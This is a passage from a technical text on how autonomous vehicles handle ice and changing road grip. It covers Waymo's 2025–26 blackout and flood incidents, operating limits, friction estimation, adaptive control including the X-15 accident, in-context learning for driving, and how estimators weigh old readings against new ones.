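The formula applies to a straight, level road. The 50 m bend from the earlier example allows only 25 km/h on ice, however far ahead the road is clear. Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope, so a 5 percent slope lowers the safe speed on ice from 36 to 26 km/h, and a 10 percent slope cancels the braking force. A car cannot stop on such a street, so it has to take another route.

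Slowing down also takes distance. Going from 50 to 36 km/h on ice takes 4 seconds and 48 m with perfect braking, so the car should slow before it reaches the ice, based on a forecast or a road temperature near freezing. It should also stay off fast roads, because traffic moving at 90 km/h approaches a car doing 36 km/h at a relative speed of 54 km/h, and the drivers behind may be on the same ice.

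### Asking a person

In a privately owned car, the owner may be able to take over. But at 50 km/h, the car travels 69 m in the five seconds an owner might need to look up and judge the road, and the owner cannot see black ice any better than the camera can. The car should therefore slow down before handing over control. Better still, before the trip starts, it can prompt the owner to drive.

A driverless taxi that needs a person's help has to request it remotely. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many cars made these requests at once.

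In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

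The cars' basic behaviour mostly worked. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to a company statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The weak point was the queue for human help. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Waits stay short at 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes.

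Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the area that lasted two minutes or more, which is how the regulator defines a stop in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it can include stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers.

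A fallback that depends on people needs enough of them to cope when every car requests help at once. On an ordinary day, requests arrive more or less independently and a small team can handle them. A blackout makes them arrive together, as would the first icy evening of the year. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there need help less often and one decision replaces hundreds of separate requests.

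### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary car cannot skid into a junction, but other traffic can still hit it. If a driver doing 50 km/h on ice sees a stopped car 60 m ahead and brakes after one second, they will hit it at 36 km/h. A car that pulls off the road may drop into a ditch hidden by snow, and one that stays in its lane may block the snowplough needed to clear the road.

The San Francisco power cut also showed how much harm stopped cars can do without a collision. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by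 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

The agency says its records cannot give a full picture, because staff put emergency work before paperwork and the power cut also disrupted traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. The ambulance delay is firmer evidence than either total because it comes from dispatch records.

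Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because every car still had to park or drive back through the same dark junctions. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that it told the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves.

Waymo apologised at a later city hearing. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both sides agreed there that emergency crews have to move too many disabled cars. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. At least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu also stopped abruptly in traffic in China, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

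A car's fallback therefore has to include a destination. A side street or car park is usually better than the car's current lane, and on an icy road it may be worth driving on at 15 km/h to reach one. Stopping in the lane makes sense only when moving is more dangerous, for example at the top of an icy slope. A fleet operator also needs people who can answer the phone and move a car within minutes.

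### Operating limits

A company can make some of these decisions before the car sets out by setting operating limits, the conditions in which a controller is approved to run. Engineers call these limits the controller's operational design domain, and they can cover places, types of road, speeds and weather. A limit that ruled out damp roads below freezing would keep the example car at home on its first icy morning. Its owner would have no car that day, but nobody would need to find a safe place to stop.

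Waymo relied on such limits after a failure in April 2026. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that an empty car had come to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit on 20 April. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane that month and was swept into a creek.

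In this case the monitoring worked but the fallback did not. Slowing down is a sensible response to a slippery road, because there is usually some speed at which the car can still stop. Deep water may be unsafe at any speed, so the car needed to stop before reaching it or turn back. A controller needs different fallbacks for different hazards, and an alarm that reports only "unusual road" does not give it enough information to choose between them.

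The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' approved scope of operation by adding weather restrictions and changing their maps to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. It could do this within hours because it owned every car. The permanent repair was still under development on 11 May, according to the regulator's letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which required Waymo to describe the repair in an amended report.

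The temporary limits soon turned out not to be enough. On 20 May an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, but the flooding began before any alert was issued, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. One passenger's 20-minute trip took two and a half hours because her car got stuck three times, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

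Limits based on forecasts fail when bad weather arrives before it is forecast. They are also too coarse for small hazards. A city-wide forecast can indicate that ice is likely overnight, but not which shaded bridge has frozen. Limits can deal with a storm that has been forecast, but the car still needs a safe speed and a fallback for hazards the forecast misses.

Suspending service can leave a city without it for months. Robotaxis returned to Atlanta the following Wednesday, but in San Antonio they stopped in late April and did not return until September. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that Waymo used the pause for software updates, including one for detecting floodwater.

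Waymo's cars had once driven into water, but during heavy rain in San Francisco in November 2026 they stopped in or near it and blocked traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo paused the service at around 11 am on 18 November, when cars were already stuck. Before the next storms, it suspended Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service before a storm loses more rides than waiting to see how bad it gets, but leaves far fewer cars on the road to get stuck.

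Regulators can also tighten the limits. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways that month after three of them entered a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The cars could still drive on city streets, so the restriction removed only the riskiest part of the service.

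### Driverless service in snow

Waymo's most detailed public description of its winter driving is a company blog post, *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025). In it, Waymo claims that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Each car also shares the weather data it gathers with the other cars in the city, and the company sets rules for when cars may operate in local conditions.

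Sharing grip readings between cars could help with the problem described earlier, that a gently driven car learns almost nothing about grip. If one car has to brake hard at an icy junction, later cars can approach it slowly. The first car still gets no warning, and a reading from 7 am may be wrong by 9 am if the sun or a gritting lorry has reached the street since then.

These remain company claims, and the post gives no figures for how often the software classifies a surface correctly, how low its friction estimates go or how much the cars slow down. It reports "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, which is at most 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles it cites for the whole system. It also says the cars already handled rain successfully, but within six months Waymo had recalled its driverless fleet because of floodwater. Driving in rain and recognising an impassable flood are different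 skills, and the same may be true of driving on snow and recognising black ice.

An ice storm in January 2026 could have provided a public test. Forecasters expected up to an inch (2.5 cm) of ice in Atlanta, and officials asked all drivers to stay off the roads from Saturday evening. The day before, Waymo had not changed its service and said it would adjust operations as needed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). May Mobility, whose cars carried a standby operator, was prepared to suspend service. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox was only mapping and collecting data there. These plans are not evidence that any of the three companies drove on the ice, let alone safely. On Monday evening, the City of Atlanta's *Winter Weather Conditions and Safety Update* (2026) still warned of black ice on bridges, in shaded areas and on untreated roads.

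Waymo drove in snow elsewhere that winter. In a statement for *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026), it cited heavy snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast as a demanding test, and it shared video of its cars on snow-covered roads in several cities. Denver had a warm, dry winter, and the cars there still had people in the driver's seat. Waymo argues that every car benefits from what one car learns. That is plausible for recognising snow, but video of successful drives does not show how often a driver had to step in.

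Winter 2026–27 should provide better evidence. Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September, covering 60 square miles (155 km²), and was still testing its vehicles in snow in late November. The company designed the sensor system on its new Ojai van partly for such weather. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, answered only "we'll see" when asked whether the cars would be safer than human drivers in Denver's bad weather.

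Waymo began tests in Detroit in October with nobody behind the wheel. The first rides are for employees, and the company has given no date for public service, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis have also reached the city. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's also use radar and laser scanners. The extra sensors may help a car detect a pedestrian in falling snow, but they do not directly measure how well its tyres will grip.

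## Adjusting within seconds without retraining

A fallback gives the car time to estimate how much grip it has. With a good estimate, it can drive as fast as the road allows, which on most winter roads is much faster than the safe speed for wet ice. Retraining the policy for each new surface would take too long and could damage skills the car will need again in spring. Fast adaptation instead keeps the network's weights fixed and changes, for example, the friction value in the dynamics model, an extra input to the policy, or the text given to a language model before it chooses an action.

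| Method | What changes on the road | What it requires | Where it suits a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious setting | Nothing | A worst case slow enough to be safe and fast enough to be useful | Low speeds, or roads where no estimate is reliable |
| Explicit estimation | A few physical quantities, such as μ | A formula that links them to measurements | Grip, load, tyre wear |
| Inference from recent history | A short numerical summary of recent driving | Training data from each kind of condition | Effects that no simple formula describes |
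| Examples in a model's context | The text or images the model reads | A large pre-trained model and time to run it | Choosing a lane or a cruising speed |

### One setting for every road

Developers can train a controller for many conditions in advance and then leave it unchanged. In domain randomization, a simulator varies friction, load and wind from run to run, and a single policy learns to cope with all of them. Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* that such a policy usually makes a conservative compromise between conditions. A car, for example, would drive on dry roads as if they were icy.

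At low speeds, the compromise reduces performance very little. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h can stop within 1.4 m even on wet ice, so estimating friction would help it little. A single setting also does not depend on a friction estimate that could be wrong, so it is a sensible choice when the sensors are unreliable. Estimating friction would help far more in a car on a route that mixes ice, slush and dry asphalt.

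### Estimating friction from slip

*Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller from Purdue University that estimates friction while the car is driving. The controller has two layers. A planner chooses a path and speed for the next five seconds and revises them 50 times a second. A tracking layer runs 200 times a second, sets the driving or braking force that holds the planned speed, and estimates friction from the car's response.

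The estimate starts with slip, the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car, divided by the speed of the car. The tracking layer compares slip with acceleration, after allowing for air drag and rolling resistance. On a straight road, the tyre formula in the study reduces to

F = Cκ − (Cκ)² / (3μN) + (Cκ)³ / (27(μN)²)

where F is the force along the road, κ is the size of the slip, N is the load on the tyre and C is its stiffness, the force per unit of slip when slip is very small. The first term does not contain μ, so friction has little effect on the force until the slip grows. For a tyre with a stiffness of 20 times its load, and with all four wheels braking equally, the formula gives these decelerations in m/s²:

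| Slip | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.183 |
| 1% | 1.82 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 3% | 4.67 | 2.83 | 0.98 |

At 0.1 percent slip, acceleration on dry asphalt and wet ice differs by only about 0.01 m/s², which sensor noise easily hides. At 1 percent slip, it differs by almost a factor of two. The estimator therefore needs some slip to distinguish the surfaces, but not a full skid.

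The tracking layer predicts the acceleration from its current friction estimate, then adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference from the measured value. It does this by adjusting 1/(3μN) and 1/(27(μN)²). The force is linear in both, so a standard least-squares method can find them without a neural network or training data.

The planner then recalculates how hard the car can brake and corner. In a bend with a 50 m radius, a drop in the estimate from 1.0 to 0.3 lowers the maximum speed from 80 to 44 km/h, so the planner begins to brake before the bend.

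The planner also keeps about 1,390 N in reserve so the tracking layer can correct errors. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with this reserve, the car's speed stays within 0.05 m/s of the plan as long as the tyres can deliver the force the controller requests. That condition becomes harder to meet as grip falls. At the lowest grip in the study, the rear tyres can supply only 1,592 N, which leaves about 200 N for the plan itself. On wet ice with half that grip, the reserve alone would exceed what the tyres can supply.

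### When learning has to stop

The formula applies only while part of the tyre's contact area grips the road. Once the whole area slides, more slip produces no more force, as in the last row of the table for μ = 0.1. An estimator that kept fitting the formula to these readings would pass the wrong friction value to the planner.

Zhou and colleagues add a monitor that measures how steeply force has risen with slip in the latest readings. If the slope falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the learning and moves the friction estimate, μ, towards the lowest value the system allows. It does this in steps because a sudden cut could leave the car above its new speed limit, and then no plan would satisfy the planner's constraints. Suppose the lowest allowed μ is 0.2 and each step moves 1/μ halfway to its limit of 5. Starting from 1.0, the estimate falls to 0.33, then 0.25, then 0.22. When the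 car slides, the system therefore assumes poor grip, which is the safer mistake, until the slope recovers and learning restarts at a high rate.

### A simulated lap

Zhou and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated 2.4 km track. After a short dry start, the friction coefficient μ changed to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and finally 0.4. They compared the controller with three planners that used the same vehicle model but a fixed friction value.

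| Controller | Assumed μ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, dry | 1.0 | Crashed after 200 m |
| Fixed, wet | 0.6 | Crashed after 262 m |
| Fixed, icy | 0.3 | Finished in 202.7 s |
| Adaptive | Started at 1.0, then estimated | Finished in 153.2 s |

The adaptive controller took 24.4 percent less time than the icy setting and was no less accurate, since both cars strayed at most 0.78 m from the intended path. The adaptive controller's estimate dropped sharply where the road became slippery and rose gradually where grip returned.

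The saving depends on the track. On a road with a μ of 0.3 throughout, the icy setting would have been correct and adaptation would have saved nothing. The planner was also set to finish quickly, so it accelerated and braked hard enough to give the estimator useful readings. A car carrying passengers through a town would provide fewer. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their controller with other adaptive ones, although several earlier systems also estimate friction while driving.

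Real ice would be a harder test than the study's "icy" surface, whose friction value of 0.3 counts as bare and wet on the Finnish scale. The study's estimator also cannot go below 0.2, which is twice the friction of wet ice. The tyre formula is another weak point. With the stiffness used above, it predicts full sliding at 1.5 percent slip when μ is 0.1, whereas the Canadian airport tests on ice and snow found peak friction near 32 percent slip. Engineers would have to fit the stiffness to winter surfaces before trusting the estimate, then repeat the comparison with a real car.

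### Where adaptive control came from

The Purdue controller uses adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) dates the field to the 1960s, when engineers in aerospace, manufacturing and process control needed controllers for machines whose behaviour was uncertain or changed over time.

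Model-reference adaptive control is one of the main methods of adaptive control. The designers first write a reference model that describes how the machine should respond to a command. The controller measures the error between the machine's response and the model's, and changes its gains, the factors that turn measurements into actions, to reduce that error. In a simple case, it updates each gain by multiplying the error by the measurement that the gain applies to and by a chosen learning rate, then subtracting the result from the gain.

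Vernade and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated joint whose friction suddenly drops, reducing its damping from 20 to 0.2 in the units of their example. The reference model has a damping of 20. The controller adds damping by pushing against the joint's velocity, so the ideal velocity gain is 0 before the change and −19.8 after it. The controller is not given either of these values, but its gains change quickly when the friction drops, and the joint continues to follow its target.

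A controller can track its target well without finding the true parameters. Vernade and colleagues count it as an achievement of adaptive control that many controllers do this without enough excitation to identify the machine fully. A gently driven car, for example, can hold its speed on ice while its friction estimate is still wrong.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident in which crew died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

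The X-15 could fly at more than six times the speed of sound and climb above 100 km, where there is almost no air for its control surfaces to push against, so no single gain suited a whole flight. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain how the aircraft's adaptive system, the Honeywell MH-96, adjusted the gain during flight. The system raised the gain until it detected oscillations at the frequencies where instability would first appear, then lowered it. This kept the gain as high as stability seemed to allow. Only one of the three X-15s had the system, and pilots generally rated that aircraft at least as highly as the other two.

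According to NASA (2015), the accident began when an experiment added to the aircraft disturbed its flight electronics. The experiment's motor had worked at lower altitudes but produced electrical arcs in thinner air. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached its peak altitude of 81 km pointing 15 degrees to the right, and later entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 36 km, but the adaptive system had begun a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that prevented the aircraft from pulling out of its dive. The aircraft broke up at about 20 km.

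The adaptive system was one of several factors that contributed to the loss. NASA names a missing indication on a critical flight instrument as a primary contributing factor. Engineers had modified the instrument for an experiment, and it did not show which mode it was in. Ground controllers also failed to tell Adams about faults they could see. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, attribute the loss to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures that affected the aircraft and the pilot's decisions.

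Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller in place of the MH-96, and the simulated aircraft recovered. They conclude that a modern design would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely, but their simulation shows only that a better controller can handle one plausible version of the fault. They assumed that the electrical fault made one control surface 80 percent less effective, and their reconstruction of the original system did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin.

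The MH-96 raised the gain when it detected no oscillation. A car's controller would make a similar mistake if it inferred good grip from the absence of skidding. When NASA later designed adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket, it kept a fixed controller and added an adaptive part that strengthens the response when tracking errors become large and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

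### A learned policy above an adaptive controller

Adaptive control can also help a learned policy cope with changes in the machine it controls. Vernade and colleagues demonstrate this on Half-Cheetah, a common benchmark that simulates a two-legged runner with six joints. They trained a running policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for a million time steps and fixed its weights. After another 200,000 steps, they halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might, and the policy's performance fell sharply.

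The policy had learned to choose joint torques, and the old torques were wrong for looser joints, but the joint angles of a good running stride had not changed. Vernade and colleagues therefore trained a version of the policy that outputs target angles, which a simple lower controller turns into torques. With fixed gains in the lower controller, the runner did only slightly better than the torque policy after the damping changed. When the lower controller adapted its gains, the runner recovered much of its performance, so the improvement came mainly from the adaptation rather than the added layer.

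Getting the combination to work took considerable care. The lower controller adapts only the gain that compensates for damping, in very small steps and within fixed bounds. Its reference model comes from 200,000 steps of normal running. A running leg hits the ground in ways this linear model cannot reproduce, so Vernade and colleagues reset the model to the measured state at every step. They acknowledge that this removes the theoretical guarantees of the linear case. They also chose which gain to adapt knowing that only the damping would change, and an engineer preparing a car for winter would not have that kind of knowledge.

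In a car, a learned policy could choose a path and speed while an adaptive layer finds the brake pressure that achieves them. This would work well for worn brake pads or a heavy load, because the brakes have force to spare. But on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, no brake pressure will produce a deceleration of 3 m/s². The adaptive layer therefore has to send its friction estimate to the policy or planner, as the Purdue controller does, so that the next command is achievable.

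### Inferring the conditions from recent driving

Explicit estimation needs a formula, and some conditions have no good formula. Slush drags on the wheels, packed snow shears under the tyres, and both happen on a half-cleared road. A neural network can learn such effects from data if it receives a short record of the car's recent actions and how the car responded.

In *Neural network vehicle models for high-performance automated driving* (2019), Nathan Spielberg and colleagues trained a neural network dynamics model on data from dry roads and snow, giving it the car's motion and control inputs from three past time steps. The same steering angle turns a car less on snow than on asphalt, so its recent motion and control inputs help indicate the surface. The network made suitable predictions for each surface without a separate friction estimate. In tests on a real car, their network approach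 also outperformed a physics-based model in the same control system.

The network could interpret that record only because its training data included both surfaces. Wet ice can be much more slippery than snow, and the method doesn't ensure accurate predictions there. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that learned vehicle models in general can lose accuracy when the tyres or the road differ from the training data. The record also covers only three time steps, so the useful readings from a hard stop on snow soon drop out of it.

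In 2021, Ashish Kumar and colleagues applied a similar idea directly to a policy, in a method for legged robots called rapid motor adaptation. They first trained a walking policy in simulation, giving it a short list of numbers that encoded the true physical conditions, such as friction and payload. They then trained a second network to infer that list from the robot's recent movements and actions. A real robot cannot measure the true conditions directly, so it uses the second network's estimate. All the weights stay fixed, and the policy changes its behaviour because the estimate it receives changes.

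Xing and colleagues point out that such methods usually learn their summary of the conditions in simulation. The summary can then represent only the kinds of variation the developers included in the simulator.

### Recognising a wind the drone has met before

Xing and colleagues used real flight data instead, with a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, flying in changing wind. Their dynamics model adds a learned correction to a standard physical prediction:

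next state = physics(state, action) + correction(state, action, z)

Here z is a short list of numbers that describes the current conditions. A network calculates z from the drone's recent states and actions. During training, one value of z has to account for many movements from the same stretch of flight, so it comes to represent what those movements have in common, such as a wind from the left. The training doesn't require wind labels, but in simulated tests with known winds, the values of z formed separate clusters for different wind directions and strengths.

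The policy also receives z as an input. Xing and colleagues draw many values of z at random, simulate flights with the matching corrections and train the policy on all of them. They shape the range of z in advance so that random values correspond to realistic conditions. In flight, the network calculates z from the latest readings, and the policy responds 50 times a second.

When the wind changed to one the model already represented, the drone returned to its normal accuracy in about one second, with the model's weights fixed. An earlier method that fits a new correction after every change took about five seconds.

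Xing and colleagues also compared average position errors, in metres, under large disturbances:

| Controller | Hovering | Following a path |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy trained in simulation | 1.228 | 1.363 |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 0.641 | 0.258 |
| Fitting a new correction after each change | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| Xing and colleagues | 0.036 | 0.064 |

Rapid motor adaptation reduced the fixed policy's path error by 81 percent, and learning from real flights reduced it much further. These two methods performed almost equally under small disturbances, so the added complexity is worthwhile mainly when conditions change a great deal.

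The drone needed retraining to adapt to a damaged propeller. When Xing and colleagues cut one, the drone's error was 52 cm, because its earlier flights had included nothing similar. The error fell to 24 cm after two rounds of further training and eventually to 12 cm. The training used new flight data to update the weights of both the dynamics model and the policy. Further training also reduced the error in intermittent wind from 41 to 9 cm. A controller can recognise a condition from recent history within a second, but only after someone has collected data on that condition.

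For a car, the first icy morning would be like the cut propeller, but by the tenth, ice could be as familiar as the wind was to the drone. A manufacturer could speed this up by including winter data from other cars before the owner's first frost. The drone experiments also had external cameras to measure position accurately and a computer on the ground to run the networks, which a car would lack. Xing and colleagues warn that noisier onboard measurements could be mistaken for a change in the dynamics and lead to incorrect policy updates.

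### Examples in a model's context

A large language model can change its behaviour when its input text changes. In-context reinforcement learning adds the model's earlier decisions and a score for each to this text. The model often makes better decisions as this record grows, although its weights stay fixed.

*Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) applied this to bad weather in the CARLA driving simulator. Once per simulated second, the model received a description of the road, the nearby vehicles and the weather. It chose whether to accelerate, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes, and a conventional planner carried out the choice. The model also scored its decision for safety, efficiency and comfort, and the decision and score became part of the record for the next second.

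The car had to change lanes in time for a highway junction on one map and for a left turn at a crossroads on the other. The tests covered four kinds of weather and three traffic densities. The table averages the published scores over the three levels of bad weather and all three densities. The best possible score is 1.

| Method | Junction: safety | Junction: efficiency | Crossroads: safety | Crossroads: efficiency |
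|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context reinforcement learning | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Same approach without the record | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Best of three answers | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Repeated self-correction | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The record of past decisions clearly helped on average, and most of the alternatives gave up either safety or efficiency. However, at the crossroads in severe weather and the densest traffic, repeated self-correction scored higher for safety (0.90) than the method did (0.86). Individual scores also vary widely. Step-by-step reasoning scored 0.15 for safety at the crossroads in clear weather with double traffic, but 1.00 with triple traffic. The tables give no error margins, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

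The model received the weather as a written description, for example that the roads were a little wet. A real car would have to generate that description from its sensors, and the description would be wrong if a camera mistook black ice for a damp road. The safety score is based on the time until a possible collision with another vehicle, so it does not directly measure whether the tyres can grip well enough for the planned braking. Khurram and colleagues also leave open how much context the method needs and whether its performance can be guaranteed at all.

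The method makes one decision a second, so it suits choices such as moving to a gritted lane or keeping a lower cruising speed, while a faster controller handles the brakes. The scores in the record should also come from measurements where possible. In the published example, the model rates its decision to accelerate on a wet road 0.8 for safety before the car carries it out. On black ice, it could give a similar score to a decision that ends in a slide, and the next prompt would present that decision as a good example.

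## Choosing how fast to discard old experience

Every estimate of current conditions depends on past readings, and a designer has to decide how long those readings should count. A friction reading from ten seconds ago helps average out sensor noise if the road has not changed, but it makes the estimate worse if the car has since driven onto ice.

### Learning rate, forgetting factor and window

A simple estimator moves part of the way towards each new measurement:

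estimate ← estimate + α(measurement − estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If the estimated friction coefficient μ is 0.80 and the next measurement is 0.60, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.78, and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.70.

Repeating this update produces a weighted average of all past measurements, in which a reading k steps old has the weight α(1 − α)^k. Engineers call 1 − α the forgetting factor and write it as λ. A data window instead averages the last N readings equally and drops the rest. With N = (2 − α)/α, the window passes on as much noise as the learning rate α does, and its readings have the same average age. Whether a designer sets α, λ or N, faster forgetting therefore follows real changes sooner but also passes on more noise.

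### The best constant rate

Suppose the road's friction coefficient drifts at random, with a standard deviation q of 0.01 per reading, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation r of 0.1. Let P be the average squared error of the estimate. Before each new measurement, the drift adds q² to P. The update then keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old error and adds a fraction α of the new noise. These errors are independent, so their variances add:

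new P = (1 − α)²(P + q²) + α²r²

After many readings P stops changing. Setting the new P equal to the old one gives

P = [(1 − α)²q² + α²r²] / [α(2 − α)]

The typical error is the square root of P. It is smallest when α²/(1 − α) = q²/r², so the best rate depends only on the ratio of drift to noise. Here q²/r² is 0.01, so the best α is about 0.095. The last two columns of the table show what happens when μ drops suddenly from 0.9 to 0.1, with ten readings a second and the car at 50 km/h.

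| α | Equivalent window | Typical error under drift | Readings until a sudden drop leaves an error of 0.1 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 readings | 0.071 | 207 | 288 m |
| 0.095 | 20 readings | 0.031 | 21 | 29 m |
| 0.5 | 3 readings | 0.058 | 3 | 4 m |

The best rate also depends on the pattern of the drift. If μ fell by 0.01 at every reading instead of wandering up and down, the estimate would lag by 0.01(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.095, the typical error would rise to 0.098. The best rate for this steady fall would be about 0.28, with a typical error of 0.048.

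### Resetting after a sudden change

Ignoring noise, the error n readings after the drop is 0.8(1 − α)^n. An error of 0.1 is still serious on ice, because the estimate is then 0.2 and the predicted stopping distance from 50 km/h is 49 m instead of 98 m. With α = 0.095, reducing the error to 0.02 takes 37 readings, or 51 m of driving. These figures assume that the tyre forces are large enough for every reading to measure the grip.

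A higher learning rate shortens the delay in responding to a change but makes the estimate noisier when conditions are stable. Designers can instead keep the rate low and add an alarm, such as the cumulative-sum test, that resets the estimator when it detects a change. After a reset, the estimator discards all earlier readings and averages the new ones equally. Its learning rate is 1 for the first new reading, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, until it falls to its usual value.

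Resetting helps most when conditions are steady between sudden changes. If the drift is 0.001 per reading, the best α is about 0.01 and the typical error is 0.010, but the estimate takes 207 readings to adjust to a drop onto ice. The drop is eight times the measurement noise, so a cumulative-sum test tuned to one false alarm per 100 hours would typically detect it after two readings. Four readings after the reset, the typical error would be about 0.05, compared with 0.75 without the reset.

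A false alarm discards good data. In this example, the typical error jumps from 0.010 to 0.1, falls to 0.032 after ten readings and comes close to its old level after about 100. Ten seconds of poorer estimates every 100 hours hardly matter. But if correlated readings set off the alarm every minute or two, the car spends roughly 8 to 17 percent of its time recovering. The controller should therefore assume low friction until a new estimate has settled. Recovering from a restart of a learned policy could take far longer, since Domberg and Schildbach's model car took over half an hour to regain its earlier reward.

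*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) divides the losses of such a system into those from forced exploration (actions chosen for the information they provide, like the car's test braking), the delay before the alarm and the relearning afterwards. It bounds the losses from false alarms and late detections separately. The average delay can be short even when a few alarms come very late. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) instead uses a delay that the test exceeds only with a chosen small probability, which is closer to what a car's designer needs.

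### Estimator wind-up

Constant forgetting works only if new information keeps replacing the old, and gentle driving provides very little information about grip. Suppose that each measurement equals φμ plus noise, where φ is near 1 in hard braking and near 0 in gentle driving. Recursive least squares, a standard method for fitting such a formula as data arrive, keeps a running total of information, R:

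R ← λR + φ²

estimate ← estimate + (φ/R)(measurement − φ × estimate)

With λ = 0.99 and continuous hard braking, R settles at 100, and each reading moves the estimate 1 percent of the way to the measurement. After a minute of driving with φ = 0, R has shrunk to 0.24. The next hard-braking reading moves the estimate 81 percent of the way, so a single noisy reading largely replaces the old estimate.

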